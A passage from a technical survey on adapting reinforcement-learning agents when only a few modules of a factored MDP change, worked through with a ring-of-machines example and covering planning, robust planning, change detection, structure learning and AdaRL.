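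*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) comes closer to modular relearning. It considers a series of deployments with D observations each. From one deployment to the next, at most a fraction c of the reward entries and at most a fraction c of the transition entries change. For each row, the agent starts with its newest data and adds older deployments one at a time, as long as a single estimate remains consistent with all of them. The agent therefore keeps a longer history for rows that have not changed than for rows that have just changed. The long-run average loss is at most of order √(c/D), ignoring logarithmic factors, provided c is at most 2/S.

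The ring is far from meeting that condition, because Maity and colleagues also work with undivided tables. In a ring of 20 machines, changing one number in machine 3's module alters an eighth of all transition entries across the 21 actions, while the condition allows about two in a million to change. Their rule for choosing histories could be applied to the rows of each module instead, but their loss bound would need a new proof.

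No published regret bound for factored MDPs appears to scale with the number of changed modules. AdaRL's guarantee is a bound on generalisation, not regret. Since errors add across modules, a natural guess is that the number of changed modules, m, could replace the total number, n, in Chen and colleagues' bound, giving √(mHJT) plus a term for the errors left in the old modules. With one changed module out of 20, this would reduce the main term by a factor of about 4.5. A proof would also have to include the regret incurred while finding the changed modules. Qu and colleagues' result suggests that this could cancel the reduction unless changes have a minimum size.

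## If one module changes, does the whole plan change?

An agent that has relearned machine 3's module still has to recompute its plan. Each module describes one machine over one step, but the plan depends on the long-run value of whole states, which reflects all the machines together. A small change to the model can therefore change parts of the plan that seem unrelated to it.

### How a local change spreads

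In the ring of four, machine 1's condition at the next step depends on machines 1 and 4. Two steps ahead it also depends on machine 3, and three steps ahead it depends on all four. If all the machines work now and nobody reboots anything, machine 1 has an 88 per cent chance of working two steps later. If machine 3 is down now, that chance is 67 per cent.

A change to one module spreads in the same way. Suppose machine 3 becomes as unreliable as it is in the second office (0.80 instead of 0.95). The change affects machine 4 after two steps and machine 1 after three. If every machine starts out working, machine 1's chance of working after three steps falls from about 80 to 77 per cent.

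The best policy can change too, including the rule for rebooting a machine whose module has not changed. Suppose machines 1 and 3 are down, machines 2 and 4 work, and every working machine earns one unit per step. In the first office all four machines have the same table, so the order in which the administrator reboots machines 1 and 3 doesn't matter. If machine 3 becomes less reliable and nothing else changes, rebooting machine 1 and then machine 3 earns an expected 4.42 units over the two steps. The opposite order earns 4.35, because machine 3 is more likely to fail again while the administrator reboots machine 1.

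Koller and Parr (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, say that the value function usually ends up depending, in an unstructured way, on every variable that influences a reward directly or indirectly. Guestrin and colleagues add that the best policy for a ring of machines may depend on the condition of every machine. Even without cables, the administrator could reboot only one machine per step, so the choice of which to reboot would depend on the condition of the others.

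### How hard is exact planning?

With an undivided table, an agent can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states, which is exponential in the number of variables. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that planning in a factored MDP is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, so no algorithm can plan for every factored MDP in time polynomial in the size of its compact model. This result doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

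Limiting the number of parents doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the hard cases in the proof use tables with at most six inputs. The result also holds for an algorithm that only has to come within a fixed amount of the best value. Changing the notation doesn't help either. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) notes that dynamic Bayesian networks and another common compact format can be converted into each other in polynomial time.

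An optimal plan for the old environment doesn't remove the difficulty either. If the reward in one of the hard problems is set to zero, every policy is optimal. Restoring the reward changes only one module, but the planner then has to solve the original hard problem. These are worst cases, though, and many practical problems have structure that a planner can use.

### Planning over groups of states

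Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with the immediate reward as a first estimate of each state's value and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the estimates settle. In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, Boutilier and colleagues run value iteration on decision trees instead of lists of states. A tree branches on state variables and stores one value at each leaf, so all the states that reach a leaf share one calculation. If an update gives different values to two states at the same leaf, the algorithm splits the leaf.

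Trees often store the same value more than once. If a value applies whenever a, b or c is true, for example, a tree has to store it three times. *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) uses algebraic decision diagrams, which merge identical branches. In one of its examples, a factory robot bolts two parts together. The probability that the parts end up connected depends on seven variables, but it is always either 0.9 or 0. A full table for this module has 128 entries, while a tree has 12 leaves and a diagram has only two.

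To evaluate an action, SPUDD starts with the diagram for the value of the next state. It multiplies in the module for one next-step variable, sums over that variable's two values, and repeats this until only present variables remain. Then it applies the discount and adds the reward. After evaluating every action, it takes the maximum over them. SPUDD exactly solved problems with up to 63 million states, using as few as a thirtieth of the nodes that trees needed. But a diagram must test variables in a fixed order, which for some functions makes it exponentially larger than a well-chosen tree.

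Both methods depend on many states having the same value. Guestrin and colleagues illustrate the best and worst cases with two problems that Boutilier and colleagues designed. Each problem has n true-or-false variables and n actions, and gives a reward only when every variable is true.

- In the problem called Linear, action k makes variable k true and all later variables false. The optimal value function needs only n + 1 leaves.
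- In Expon, action k makes variable k true only if all earlier variables are true, and then makes those earlier variables false. The best policy has to count through the binary numbers one at a time. Every state is a different distance from the goal and so has a different value. With 20 variables, a tree or diagram needs over a million leaves.

Expon shows that a model made of short rules can still have an enormous plan. One remedy is to give up some accuracy. In *Approximating Value Trees in Structured Dynamic Programming*, Boutilier and Dearden (1996) prune the trees so that each leaf covers a range of values.

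### Adding up local values

Guestrin and colleagues take a different approach. They approximate the value function by a weighted sum of basis functions, each of which looks at only a few variables. For the ring, the simplest choice is a constant plus one term for each machine:

V(x) ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

where xᵢ is 1 if machine i works and 0 if it is down. Five weights replace 16 separate values, and for 20 machines 21 weights replace about a million. A sum can also assign a different value to every state, which a small tree cannot.

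The next step is to look one step ahead. The expected next value of xᵢ is just machine i's chance of working, which comes straight from its module. The planner can therefore compute the expected value of the next state from the modules, without listing any states:

expected next value = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ P(i works next | xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁, a)

The planner then chooses the weights with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. There is one constraint for each state x and action a:

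V(x) ≥ R(x, a) + γ × (expected next value)

These constraints keep the estimates from falling below the true optimal values, and the minimisation lowers the estimates as far as the basis functions allow. There are 80 constraints for four machines and about 22 million for 20.

Variable elimination makes this number manageable. For a given action, all the constraints hold if the worst one does, so the planner only has to find the state where the right-hand side exceeds the left by the most. That excess is a sum of terms that each involve only a few machines. Machine 4 appears only in its own terms and in machine 1's term, so the planner can consider it separately. For each of the four combinations of states of machines 1 and 3, the planner compares the result with machine 4 working to the result with it down, and records the larger. This removes machine 4 from the problem, and the planner then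 does the same for machines 3, 2 and 1.

The weights are still unknown, so the planner cannot calculate these maxima yet. It adds each one to the linear program as a new unknown, constrained to be at least as large as both results. Guestrin and colleagues prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one. The new program is larger for four machines, with 204 constraints instead of 80, but much smaller for 20 machines, with about 4,900 instead of 22 million. The saving depends on how the machines are connected. In a one-way ring, no step involves more than three machines, but in a densely connected network a single step may involve nearly all of them.

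Guestrin and colleagues used this approach to solve problems with over 10⁴⁰ states, about as many as 133 yes-or-no variables produce. They could compare their results with the true optimum only for networks of up to ten machines. In a one-way ring of eight machines, with basis functions for neighbouring pairs, the estimated values were off by about 10 per cent and the resulting policy fell 6 per cent short of the optimum. For larger networks, they relied on an upper bound on the loss.

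They also compared the linear program with Apricodd, an approximate version of SPUDD. On Linear, both found the same policy, and Apricodd was faster. On Expon, Apricodd's running time grew exponentially, while the linear program found the optimal policy in polynomial time. The third test was a more complicated computer network in which machines also run jobs. The two methods performed similarly with up to four or five machines, but with more, Apricodd became much slower and its policies got worse.

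This favours sums when many local rewards add up, which seems common in practice. Tree methods have the advantage of finding their structure automatically, whereas someone has to choose the basis functions for a sum, and a poor choice can produce a poor policy.

### Which parts of the plan move?

The approximate plan for the ring shows what an edited module does. Compared with doing nothing, rebooting machine i gives a bonus of

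γ wᵢ × (1 − chance that i works next without a reboot)

and the administrator picks the machine with the largest bonus. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses are:

| Machine i now | Predecessor now | Bonus in the first office | Bonus for machine 3 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0.88 wᵢ | 0.88 w₃ |
| down | working | 0.86 wᵢ | 0.86 w₃ |
| working | down | 0.47 wᵢ | 0.47 w₃ |
| working | working | 0.045 wᵢ | 0.18 w₃ |

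The edit directly changes one entry. When all four machines work, the administrator should now reboot machine 3 as a precaution, provided its weight is more than a quarter of each of the others. The edit can also shift all five weights, because the linear program sets them together. For example, if w₃ falls below w₁, machine 1 takes priority when both machines are down and their predecessors are working, as in the exact calculation earlier.

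When one module changes, the values of all the states may change while most decisions stay the same. Koller and Parr show that some policies can be written as a short ordered list of conditions and actions, as long as each action affects few variables. An engineer could compare the old and new lists to see which decisions had changed.

### Three ways to respond

**Replanning with the edited model** takes computing time but no new data beyond what the agent needed to relearn the module. The agent can reuse much of its earlier work. In the ring's linear program, only machine 3's one-step prediction changes, and only for the four actions that don't reboot it, but the agent still has to solve the program again.

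An agent without time to replan could keep its old values and use the edited module only to look one step ahead. Guestrin and colleagues give a bound that applies here:

loss ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ) × (largest mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation)

Suppose the old values were exact, and let D be the most that machine 3's condition can add to the value of a state. With γ = 0.9, lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.80 creates a mismatch of at most 0.9 × 0.15 × D, so the loss is at most about 2.4D. If the probability had fallen only to 0.94, the loss would be at most about 0.16D, and replanning might not be worthwhile.

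The agent can use a policy that takes the change factor θ as an input. The agent plans in advance for many values of θ, and then only has to estimate θ in the new environment.

An agent that cannot wait to find out exactly what has changed can use one cautious policy for a range of module values. *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (Delgado, Sanner and de Barros, 2011) gives the example of traffic lights. The share of cars that turn at a junction varies with the time of day, holidays and traffic elsewhere, so a controller needs a policy that works across a range of turning probabilities.

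### Planning for the worst case

A robust factored MDP replaces each module's probabilities with a set of possible values. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

V(s) = maxₐ min_P [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where P ranges over every transition function that the modules' sets allow. If machine 3's chance of continuing to work lies between 0.80 and 0.95 and everything else is known, the worst case is always 0.80, because a working machine is never worse than a failed one. The cautious policy is then simply the best policy for 0.80. The calculation is harder when several modules are uncertain or when the worst value depends on the state, as with wind that might blow a drone towards an obstacle on either side.

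With several uncertain modules, the joint probabilities are products of unknowns, which a linear program cannot handle directly. A simple workaround is to bound each joint outcome separately, but this allows impossible cases. In an example adapted from Schnitzer and colleagues, machine A will work at the next step with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and machine B with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Separate bounds would allow a 0.18 chance that both work, 0.14 that only A works, 0.24 that only B works and 0.44 that neither does. But B would then work with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, above its limit of 0.3. A planner that guards against such cases is more pessimistic than it needs to be.

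Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case always occurs with every module at an extreme point of its set. Checking every combination of extreme points gives the exact answer, but the number of combinations can grow very quickly. Their faster method treats each product h = pq as a new unknown and limits it with four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes. For example, if p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, so

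h ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀

The inequalities never exclude a possible case, so they give a safe lower bound on the value. On all seven test problems, this bound matched the exact answer to the precision reported, while separate bounds gave results 8 to 36 per cent worse. In an aircraft-avoidance problem, McCormick envelopes took 44 seconds and the exact method took 2,536. For a ring of ten machines connected in both directions, the two methods took about the same time.

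The same experiments show how much caution costs. As the ranges widen, the best performance that any policy can guarantee falls:

| Range around each probability | Aircraft: guaranteed chance of arriving safely | Ring of ten: guaranteed reward over 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ± 0.01 | 0.85 | 54.7 |
| ± 0.025 | 0.73 | 50.7 |
| ± 0.04 | 0.56 | 47.4 |
| ± 0.1 | 0.04 | 39.7 |

A range of ± 0.1 leaves the aircraft with almost no guarantee, although its policy might still do well in practice. These tests treated every module as uncertain. An agent that knows that only machine 3 might have changed can give a range to that module alone and avoid most of this loss.

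Factoring also reduces the data needed for a useful guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues had agents learn each range from experience, with 99.99 per cent confidence that the true model lay inside all of them. For the ring, their method needed 13,000 sample runs to match the guarantee an undivided model reached after a million, and for a pair of delivery drones it needed 1,300.

The method still calculates a value for every state, and its largest test had 262,144 of them, far fewer than the 10⁴⁰ that Guestrin and colleagues handled. Earlier robust methods used sums of basis functions to reach larger problems, but Schnitzer and colleagues object that these don't guarantee the policy's performance. (Delgado and colleagues do report error bounds for their own approximate method, which uses decision diagrams.)

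An agent can combine caution with replanning. It could start in the new office with a wide range for machine 3, act cautiously, and replan as new data narrow the range. Schnitzer and colleagues' learning agents do something similar while they explore, recalculating their plans whenever the number of samples for any module has doubled.

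## How can an agent find the modules and tell which have changed?

Most of the savings described so far require an agent to know the graph and which module has changed. An agent that has only logs from the two offices has to work out both. If the logs record every state variable, the agent can do this with statistical tests, under certain assumptions. If the logs contain camera images instead, the agent first has to find the variables, which is much harder.

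### Finding the parents

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for any fixed value of the third, knowing one does not help predict the other. An agent can use conditional independence to find machine 3's parents.

Suppose failures have spread around the ring, so that machine 2 is down on 5 per cent of the steps when machine 1 works and on half of the steps when machine 1 is down. Consider only steps on which machine 3 works and nobody reboots it. Machine 3 then works at the next step 93 per cent of the time if machine 1 works now, and 71 per cent if machine 1 is down. This looks like an effect of machine 1, but it disappears when the agent compares steps with machine 2 in the same condition:

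| Machine 2 now | Chance that machine 3 works next, machine 1 working | Same chance, machine 1 down |
|---|---|---|
| working | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| down | 0.475 | 0.475 |

The agent therefore leaves out the arrow from machine 1 to machine 3. It keeps the arrow from machine 2 because machine 2's effect remains however the agent groups the data by the other machines. Each arrow points from the earlier state to the later one.

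### Adding the environment's index

To find the changed modules, the agent pools the logs from both offices and adds a column k, which is 1 for the first office and 2 for the second. A module is stable if

xᵢ′ ⊥ k | pa(xᵢ′), a

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once we know the parents and the action, the office makes no difference to the variable's next value.

The agent has to compare steps on which a module's parents are in the same condition. Suppose machine 3 is down on 10 per cent of steps in the first office and 30 per cent in the second. A working machine 4 then keeps working 90 per cent of the time in the first office and 81 per cent in the second, so it seems less reliable there. But its chance of continuing to work is 0.95 in both offices when machine 3 is working and 0.475 in both when machine 3 is down, so its module is stable. Machine 3's module fails the test, because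 machine 3's chance of continuing to work still differs between the offices when the agent compares only steps on which machines 2 and 3 both work.

With limited data, the test can miss a real change or flag a row that hasn't changed. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the agent needs about 70 visits to the changed row in each office for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop from 0.95 to 0.80. But a ring of 20 machines has 80 rows without reboots, and testing each at this level would flag about four of them by chance even if nothing had changed. With a threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, the agent needs about 170 visits in each office for the same chance of detection. *Active Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* notes that methods based on independence tests are optimal with unlimited data but less successful on finite samples.

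### What the theorems guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove that the test works for AdaRL's equations when the agent observes the state variables. They assume the Markov condition (the data contain every independence that the graph implies) and faithfulness (the data contain no others). The graph is then identifiable, meaning unlimited data determine it uniquely. The agent doesn't need to know the functions in the equations or observe the change factors θ, because the index k stands in for θ.

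Feng and colleagues prove two similar propositions for change factors that vary over time.

| Result | What the agent observes | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, theorem | states, actions, rewards, environment index | arrows from states and actions to next states and rewards; which of these modules differ between environments |
| Feng and colleagues, first proposition | states, actions, rewards, change factors | the whole graph, including arrows between change factors |
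| Feng and colleagues, second proposition | states, actions, rewards, time | arrows from states and actions to next states and rewards; which of these modules change over time |

The second proposition uses the time step in place of the environment's index, so it requires the change factors to be a smooth function of time. The proofs also assume that actions do not depend on the state, as when an agent acts at random while collecting data.

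If the change factors are hidden, an agent can't tell from the data how many there are. For example, when gravity changes in Cartpole, the test flags both velocity modules but doesn't show whether one change factor or two caused the changes.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a timer switches machines 1 and 2 on and off together. In the log they are always in the same condition, so once the agent knows the condition of one, the other adds nothing to its prediction for machine 3. A log of any length fits an arrow from machine 1 to machine 3 as well as it fits the true arrow from machine 2. Feng and colleagues warn that deterministic relations like this can violate faithfulness. The wrong arrow doesn't affect predictions while the timer runs, but an agent that used it in an office without a timer would mispredict machine 3.

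Faithfulness also fails when effects cancel. Suppose machine 2 works on 90 per cent of steps in both offices. When machine 2 is working, machine 3's chance of continuing to work falls from 0.95 in one office to 0.93 in the other, and when machine 2 is down, it rises from 0.475 to 0.655. The average is about 0.90 in both offices. Many test-based methods drop an arrow as soon as they find any grouping in which two variables look independent. An agent that used such a method and tested this average first would conclude that the module is stable, although both rows have changed. Huang and colleagues assume that such coincidences do not occur, and acknowledge that their method may detect only some of the changed modules if they do. Grouping by all the machines would avoid the problem, but with 20 machines it would spread the data over about a million groups.

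Hidden variables can cause errors if they vary within an environment. The second office's altitude is constant, so the index can stand in for it, and the test correctly flags any machine that runs differently in thin air. But the server room's temperature varies from step to step, so it can produce the false arrows and apparent changes described earlier, and no grouping by recorded variables will remove them.

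The agent also has to record the variables faster than they influence one another. Suppose the administrator logs the ring only at every second step. Machine 3 can then affect machine 4 between two entries, so the apparent module for machine 4 includes machine 3's rule. If all the machines work now, machine 4's chance of working at the next entry is 88 per cent in the first office and 81 per cent in the second, so the test would show a change in both machine 3 and machine 4. Influence within a step can also leave the direction of an arrow undecided. The mechanism shift score described earlier is one way to determine the direction.

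### Learning the graph by acting

If an agent can act, it can create comparisons missing from its log. For example, if machines 1 and 2 are both down, it can reboot one of them and see how machine 3 responds.

Jonsson and Barto, in *Active Learning of Dynamic Bayesian Networks in Markov Decision Processes*, developed a way to choose such actions. Their algorithm grows a decision tree for each pair of a state variable and an action. It adds a branch if doing so improves a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises extra parameters, but only after collecting a minimum number of observations for every possible branch. Each action has its own trees, so the agent's choice of action determines which trees receive the next observation. The agent chooses the action that spreads observations most evenly across the possible branches. For example, if machine 2 is down and the records for "do nothing"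 contain few such cases, the agent has a reason to do nothing.

This worked well in small tasks. In a coffee-delivery task with six yes-or-no variables, the agent found correct branches faster than a random agent. In a taxi task that required 21 branches, the standard penalty made it miss many of them. With a tenth of that penalty, both agents found all 21, and the random agent was slower. But in a factory task with 75,000 states and 162 branches, neither agent came close to the true model in 200 million steps, and the random agent did better. Jonsson and Barto suggest that their agent kept its counts balanced in one region and neglected the rest.

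Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007), in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, gave a guarantee for an agent that learns the graph while it acts. The cost depends on the number k of possible parent sets. With n variables and at most D parents each, k is the number of ways to choose D variables from n, or 190 for two parents among 20 machines. To find the parents of one variable under one action, their method needs a number of samples of order

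(k² / ε²) ln(k/δ)

where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, replaced k² with k, which in this example means 190 instead of 36,100.

Their algorithm builds a separate predictor from each possible parent set. When two predictors give different probabilities, it compares their squared errors, and after enough such cases it discards the less accurate one. Suppose machines 1 and 3 are working and machine 2 is down. A predictor that uses machine 2's state gives machine 3 a 0.475 chance of working at the next step, while one that uses machine 1's state instead gives it 0.93. Their average squared errors are about 0.25 and 0.45, so the algorithm soon discards the second predictor.

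In a simulated ring of eight machines with influence in both directions, this algorithm found the graph much faster than the method of Strehl and colleagues, though an agent that already had the graph was faster still. In a stock-trading task, it performed as well as an agent that already had the graph, within the margin of error.

Both methods require the maximum number of parents as an input. Chakraborty and Stone (2011) removed this requirement for ergodic problems, in which an agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Vigorito and Barto (2009) extended graph learning to continuous states and actions.

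### The regret from not knowing the graph

Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, gave the first regret bound for an agent that starts without the graph. Their agent keeps a candidate parent set as long as adding more variables doesn't change the set's predictions by more than sampling error would explain. For example, it discards {1, 3} as the parents of machine 3 once it has enough data to show that adding machine 2 changes the prediction. With high probability the agent keeps the true set, and any other set it keeps must make nearly the same predictions. The agent can therefore plan well without identifying the true parents. This is enough for a single environment, but if a timer links machines 1 and 2, the agent keeps both {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and only one of them is safe to use in an office without the timer.

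The regret still grows as √T, where T is the number of steps, but the bound is larger than a comparable one for a known graph by a factor of

C(n, m) √L

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m parents from n possible inputs, and L is the number of rows in a module's table. If the inputs are the machines and a yes-or-no reboot choice for each, then m = 3 and L = 8. The full factor is about 160 for four machines and 28,000 for 20. The actual increase in regret may be much smaller, and Rosenberg and Mansour leave open whether the factor C(n, m) is necessary. In their experiment on a ring of four servers, the agent had similar regret to an agent that knew the graph, and much lower regret than an agent with an undivided table. The algorithm can use partial knowledge, so an agent that already had a graph from the first office could avoid much of the increase.

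The same paper also narrows the gap between Chen and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for known graphs to a logarithmic factor. Rosenberg and Mansour raised the lower bound by constructing a problem that forces an agent to learn about its modules one at a time.

### Starting from images

The theorems above assume that someone has chosen the state variables and recorded their values. Running the tests on pixels would not help, because a new background colour in Pong changes most of the pixels. The agent has to extract a few variables from the images, and *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) explains why good predictions don't guarantee the right variables. Rotated variables can fit the data equally well, as in the earlier example with u and v. Huang and colleagues train a version of AdaRL on images, with penalties that favour few arrows and small differences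 between environments, but their identifiability theorem doesn't cover that version.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use the agent's actions to choose among the possible descriptions. They give the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for warm or cold light. Comparing what happens after flipping the power switch with what happens after doing nothing isolates the lamp's power, because the colour behaves the same way in both cases. In symbols, let x be the image, s the hidden state, a₀ the action of doing nothing and sⱼ the only variable that action a affects. Then

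log [ P(x′ | x, a) / P(x′ | x, a₀) ] = log [ P(sⱼ′ | s, a) / P(sⱼ′ | s, a₀) ]

The factors for all other variables cancel, and so does the unknown function that turns states into images. The method, called ACF, trains classifiers to estimate these ratios.

They prove that ACF recovers each variable, up to its order in the list and an invertible change of scale, under four main conditions:

- Each image determines the state.
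- Some action affects each variable in a way that differs enough from doing nothing.
- The learned model fits the dynamics.
- In the learned description, each action affects at most one variable.

The last condition is the weak point because it concerns the result of training, not the environment. The researchers only conjecture that their training method tends to satisfy it.

In three simple visual tasks, ACF separated the variables better than earlier methods. The hardest task was DoorKey, in which the agent must find a key and open a door. There, the learned variables scored an average of 0.57 for matching their true counterparts, where 1 is perfect, and 0.25 for overlap with other variables, where 0 is ideal. Without ACF's central idea, the comparison to doing nothing, the scores were 0.51 and 0.24, so that idea accounts for only a modest part of the performance.

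ACF also misses variables that the agent cannot control. In DoorKey, it did not recover the door's vertical position, which stays fixed during an episode. In the ring, it might separate the machines, since each has its own reboot action, but nothing in the method would lead it to isolate the room's temperature. The tests measured how well ACF separated the variables, but not whether an agent could then identify a changed module in a new environment.

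### Splitting an undivided model

An engineer may already have a good single model and want to split it into modules. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for transducers, which are models with internal memory that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. POMDPs are a special case. In a grid world, for example, one module can track horizontal position from only the left and right actions, while another tracks vertical position from only up and down.

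If the engineer can inspect the model's hidden variables, a measure called intransducibility shows when no transducer could generate a proposed group of variables from its inputs. Without access to the hidden variables, the engineer can use a measure called acausality, which checks whether a proposed part would need its inputs before they arrive. A valid part has to satisfy

P(past outputs | past inputs, future inputs) = P(past outputs | past inputs)

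Suppose machine 1 affects machine 2 one step later, but machine 2 does not affect machine 1. A part that takes machine 1 as input and produces machine 2 as output meets this condition. A part with the input and output swapped fails it, because a later failure of machine 2 is evidence that machine 1 was already down.

The results cover only feedforward networks, in which outputs never influence later inputs. They would apply to a line of machines but not to the ring split into its four machines, because machine 1's failures eventually affect machine 1 itself through machine 4.

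### Finding the difference that caused a failure

A test for changes can flag many differences that do not affect the agent's performance. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the differences that affect it. In their example, a Pong-playing agent scores 21 in a learned model of the game but only 15 in the real environment, where the screen sometimes goes black. Only two of the 15 blackouts cause the drop in score. One comes at step 536, and the agent loses the point around step 600.

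To find these two steps, the method replays the game with the model's prediction in place of the real transition at selected steps, and records how the score changes. It gives each step a Shapley value, which is the average change in score from replacing that step, taken across combinations of other replacements. A game of about 1,860 steps has too many combinations to try them all, so the method splits the game in half, discards any part whose replacement makes almost no difference, and splits what remains. Eleven rounds are enough to reach single steps, and the method can handle up to a million steps. Discarding whole blocks could in principle miss two errors whose effects cancel.

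Li and colleagues found that the method correctly located corrupted observations, wrong rewards and violations of physics across several sets of games and control tasks. The method identifies time steps rather than modules, but an agent with a factored model could try the same experiment on its modules. It could simulate the second office with machine 3's old rule restored, measure how much of the lost reward returned, and then do the same for each of the other differences.

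## How can a policy be carried over by estimating only what changed?

After finding which modules changed in a new environment, an agent could relearn them and plan again. AdaRL, the method of Huang and colleagues, avoids replanning by training in advance a policy that takes the change factors θ as inputs.

### The algorithm

AdaRL has five steps:

1. The agent acts at random in every source environment and records what happens. For Cartpole, it collects 10,000 trials of 40 steps from each one.
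2. It fits one model to all the data. The environments share the model's functions and masks, but each has its own θ.
3. It uses the masks to find the state variables and change factors that have a path to future reward, and drops the rest.
4. It trains one policy in all the source environments at once, with the remaining variables and change factors as inputs.
5. It collects a few samples in the target environment, estimates θ with everything else fixed, and uses the policy without further training.

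If the agent sees only images, fitting the model also means finding the state variables. A neural network called an encoder infers the state from the images, rewards and actions so far. Training adjusts the encoder, the model's functions, the masks and the change factors together to maximise

L = L_rec + L_pred − L_KL − L_reg

- L_rec measures how well the model reproduces the current image and the reward that follows.
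- L_pred measures how well it predicts the next image and the reward after that.
- L_KL is a penalty for disagreement between the encoder, which infers the state with the help of the latest image, and the transition modules, which predict it from the previous state and action.
- L_reg is a penalty on complexity. It is a weighted sum of the mask entries and of the differences in θ between every pair of environments.

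Because of L_reg, training tends to remove an arrow unless the arrow improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. L_reg also keeps the change factors of two environments close together unless the data show a difference. The researchers still had to choose the model's size. They allowed 20 state variables for Cartpole, although the game has four, and gave θ one to three numbers depending on the kind of change.

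The policy comes from Q-learning. Q(s, a, θ) is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, θ)

where r is the reward the agent received and s′ is the state it reached. The policy picks the action with the highest Q. A single network learns from all the source environments, so it can learn how the best action varies with θ.

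Estimating θ takes little data because θ contains few numbers. Cartpole is especially easy because its equations have no random term. If the agent can see the exact state, a single step with the pole off vertical is in principle enough to work out gravity. A machine's reliability takes longer to estimate because each visit provides only a yes or a no. After 50 visits to the relevant row, an estimate of a 0.80 chance still has a standard error of about 0.06.

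An agent that keeps training in its new environment usually needs far more data than one that estimates only what changed. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent driving a physical model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in the car's dynamics, and about 40,000 to adapt from a simulated car to the physical one. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with AdaRL, which also benefits from training on several versions of the change beforehand. The car paper suggests including changes during training to speed up adaptation.

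### Which inputs the policy needs

Huang and colleagues call the policy's inputs the compact representation and define it recursively. A state variable belongs to it if

- it has an arrow to the next reward, or
- it has an arrow to the next value of a variable that already belongs.

A change factor belongs if it has an arrow to the reward or to a state variable that belongs.

Suppose three machines stand in a line, so that machine 1 affects machine 2 and machine 2 affects machine 3. Only machine 2 earns money. Four things can differ between offices: the reliability of machine 1, the reliability of machine 3, the false-alarm rate of the warning lights, and how much machine 2 earns.

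The rule includes machine 2 because it has an arrow to the reward, and machine 1 because it has an arrow to machine 2. It leaves out machine 3, which affects only itself. The policy therefore needs the conditions of machines 1 and 2, the reliability of machine 1, and the reward from machine 2. It doesn't need the false-alarm rate or anything about machine 3, however unreliable that machine becomes. If a cable ran from machine 3 to machine 1, the policy would also need machine 3's condition and reliability.

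Huang and colleagues prove that, under the Markov condition and faithfulness, the compact representation is minimal and sufficient for learning policies across environments. In *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2021) apply the same recursion to a single environment and prove a similar result. In their example, someone deciding when to cross a street sees a great deal of detail but might need only a yes-or-no variable for the colour of the traffic light.

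When the agent observes the state, the compact representation is sufficient because nothing outside it can affect future reward. But it may not be minimal. Suppose the company also earns money from solar panels. Sunshine then belongs to the compact representation because it affects the reward. But the administrator can't influence sunshine and it doesn't affect the machines, so the best machine to reboot is the same whether or not the sun is shining.

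Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result that covers this case. If some variables evolve regardless of everything the agent does, and part of the reward depends only on them, the value function splits into two terms:

V(s) = (value of the uncontrollable rewards) + (value of the other rewards)

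The agent's actions don't affect the value of the uncontrollable rewards, so any policy that is best for the other rewards is best overall. The uncontrollable variables can still matter to the policy if they affect the other rewards or the rest of the state, but sunshine does neither.

The proof of minimality wrongly treats a variable as necessary if it is statistically related to the action given the total future reward. Sunshine meets this condition, even though the administrator doesn't need to know the weather to choose what to reboot. If income was high on a dull day, the administrator probably made a good choice, so the weather and the choice are related given the income.

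Keeping the solar income in the reward also slows learning, because it adds variation that the agent's choices don't affect. Dietterich and colleagues give a bound on the number of trial runs needed to estimate a policy's value, and this bound is proportional to the variance of the total reward. If the solar income and the machines' income are independent and have equal variance, removing the solar income halves the bound.

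Machine 2's reward is another input that the policy may not need. If machine 2 is the only source of reward and reboots carry no penalty, doubling its reward doubles the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. It therefore seems safer to claim only that the recursion gives a sufficient, often small, set of inputs when the agent can see the state.

### When a change in the signals changes the policy

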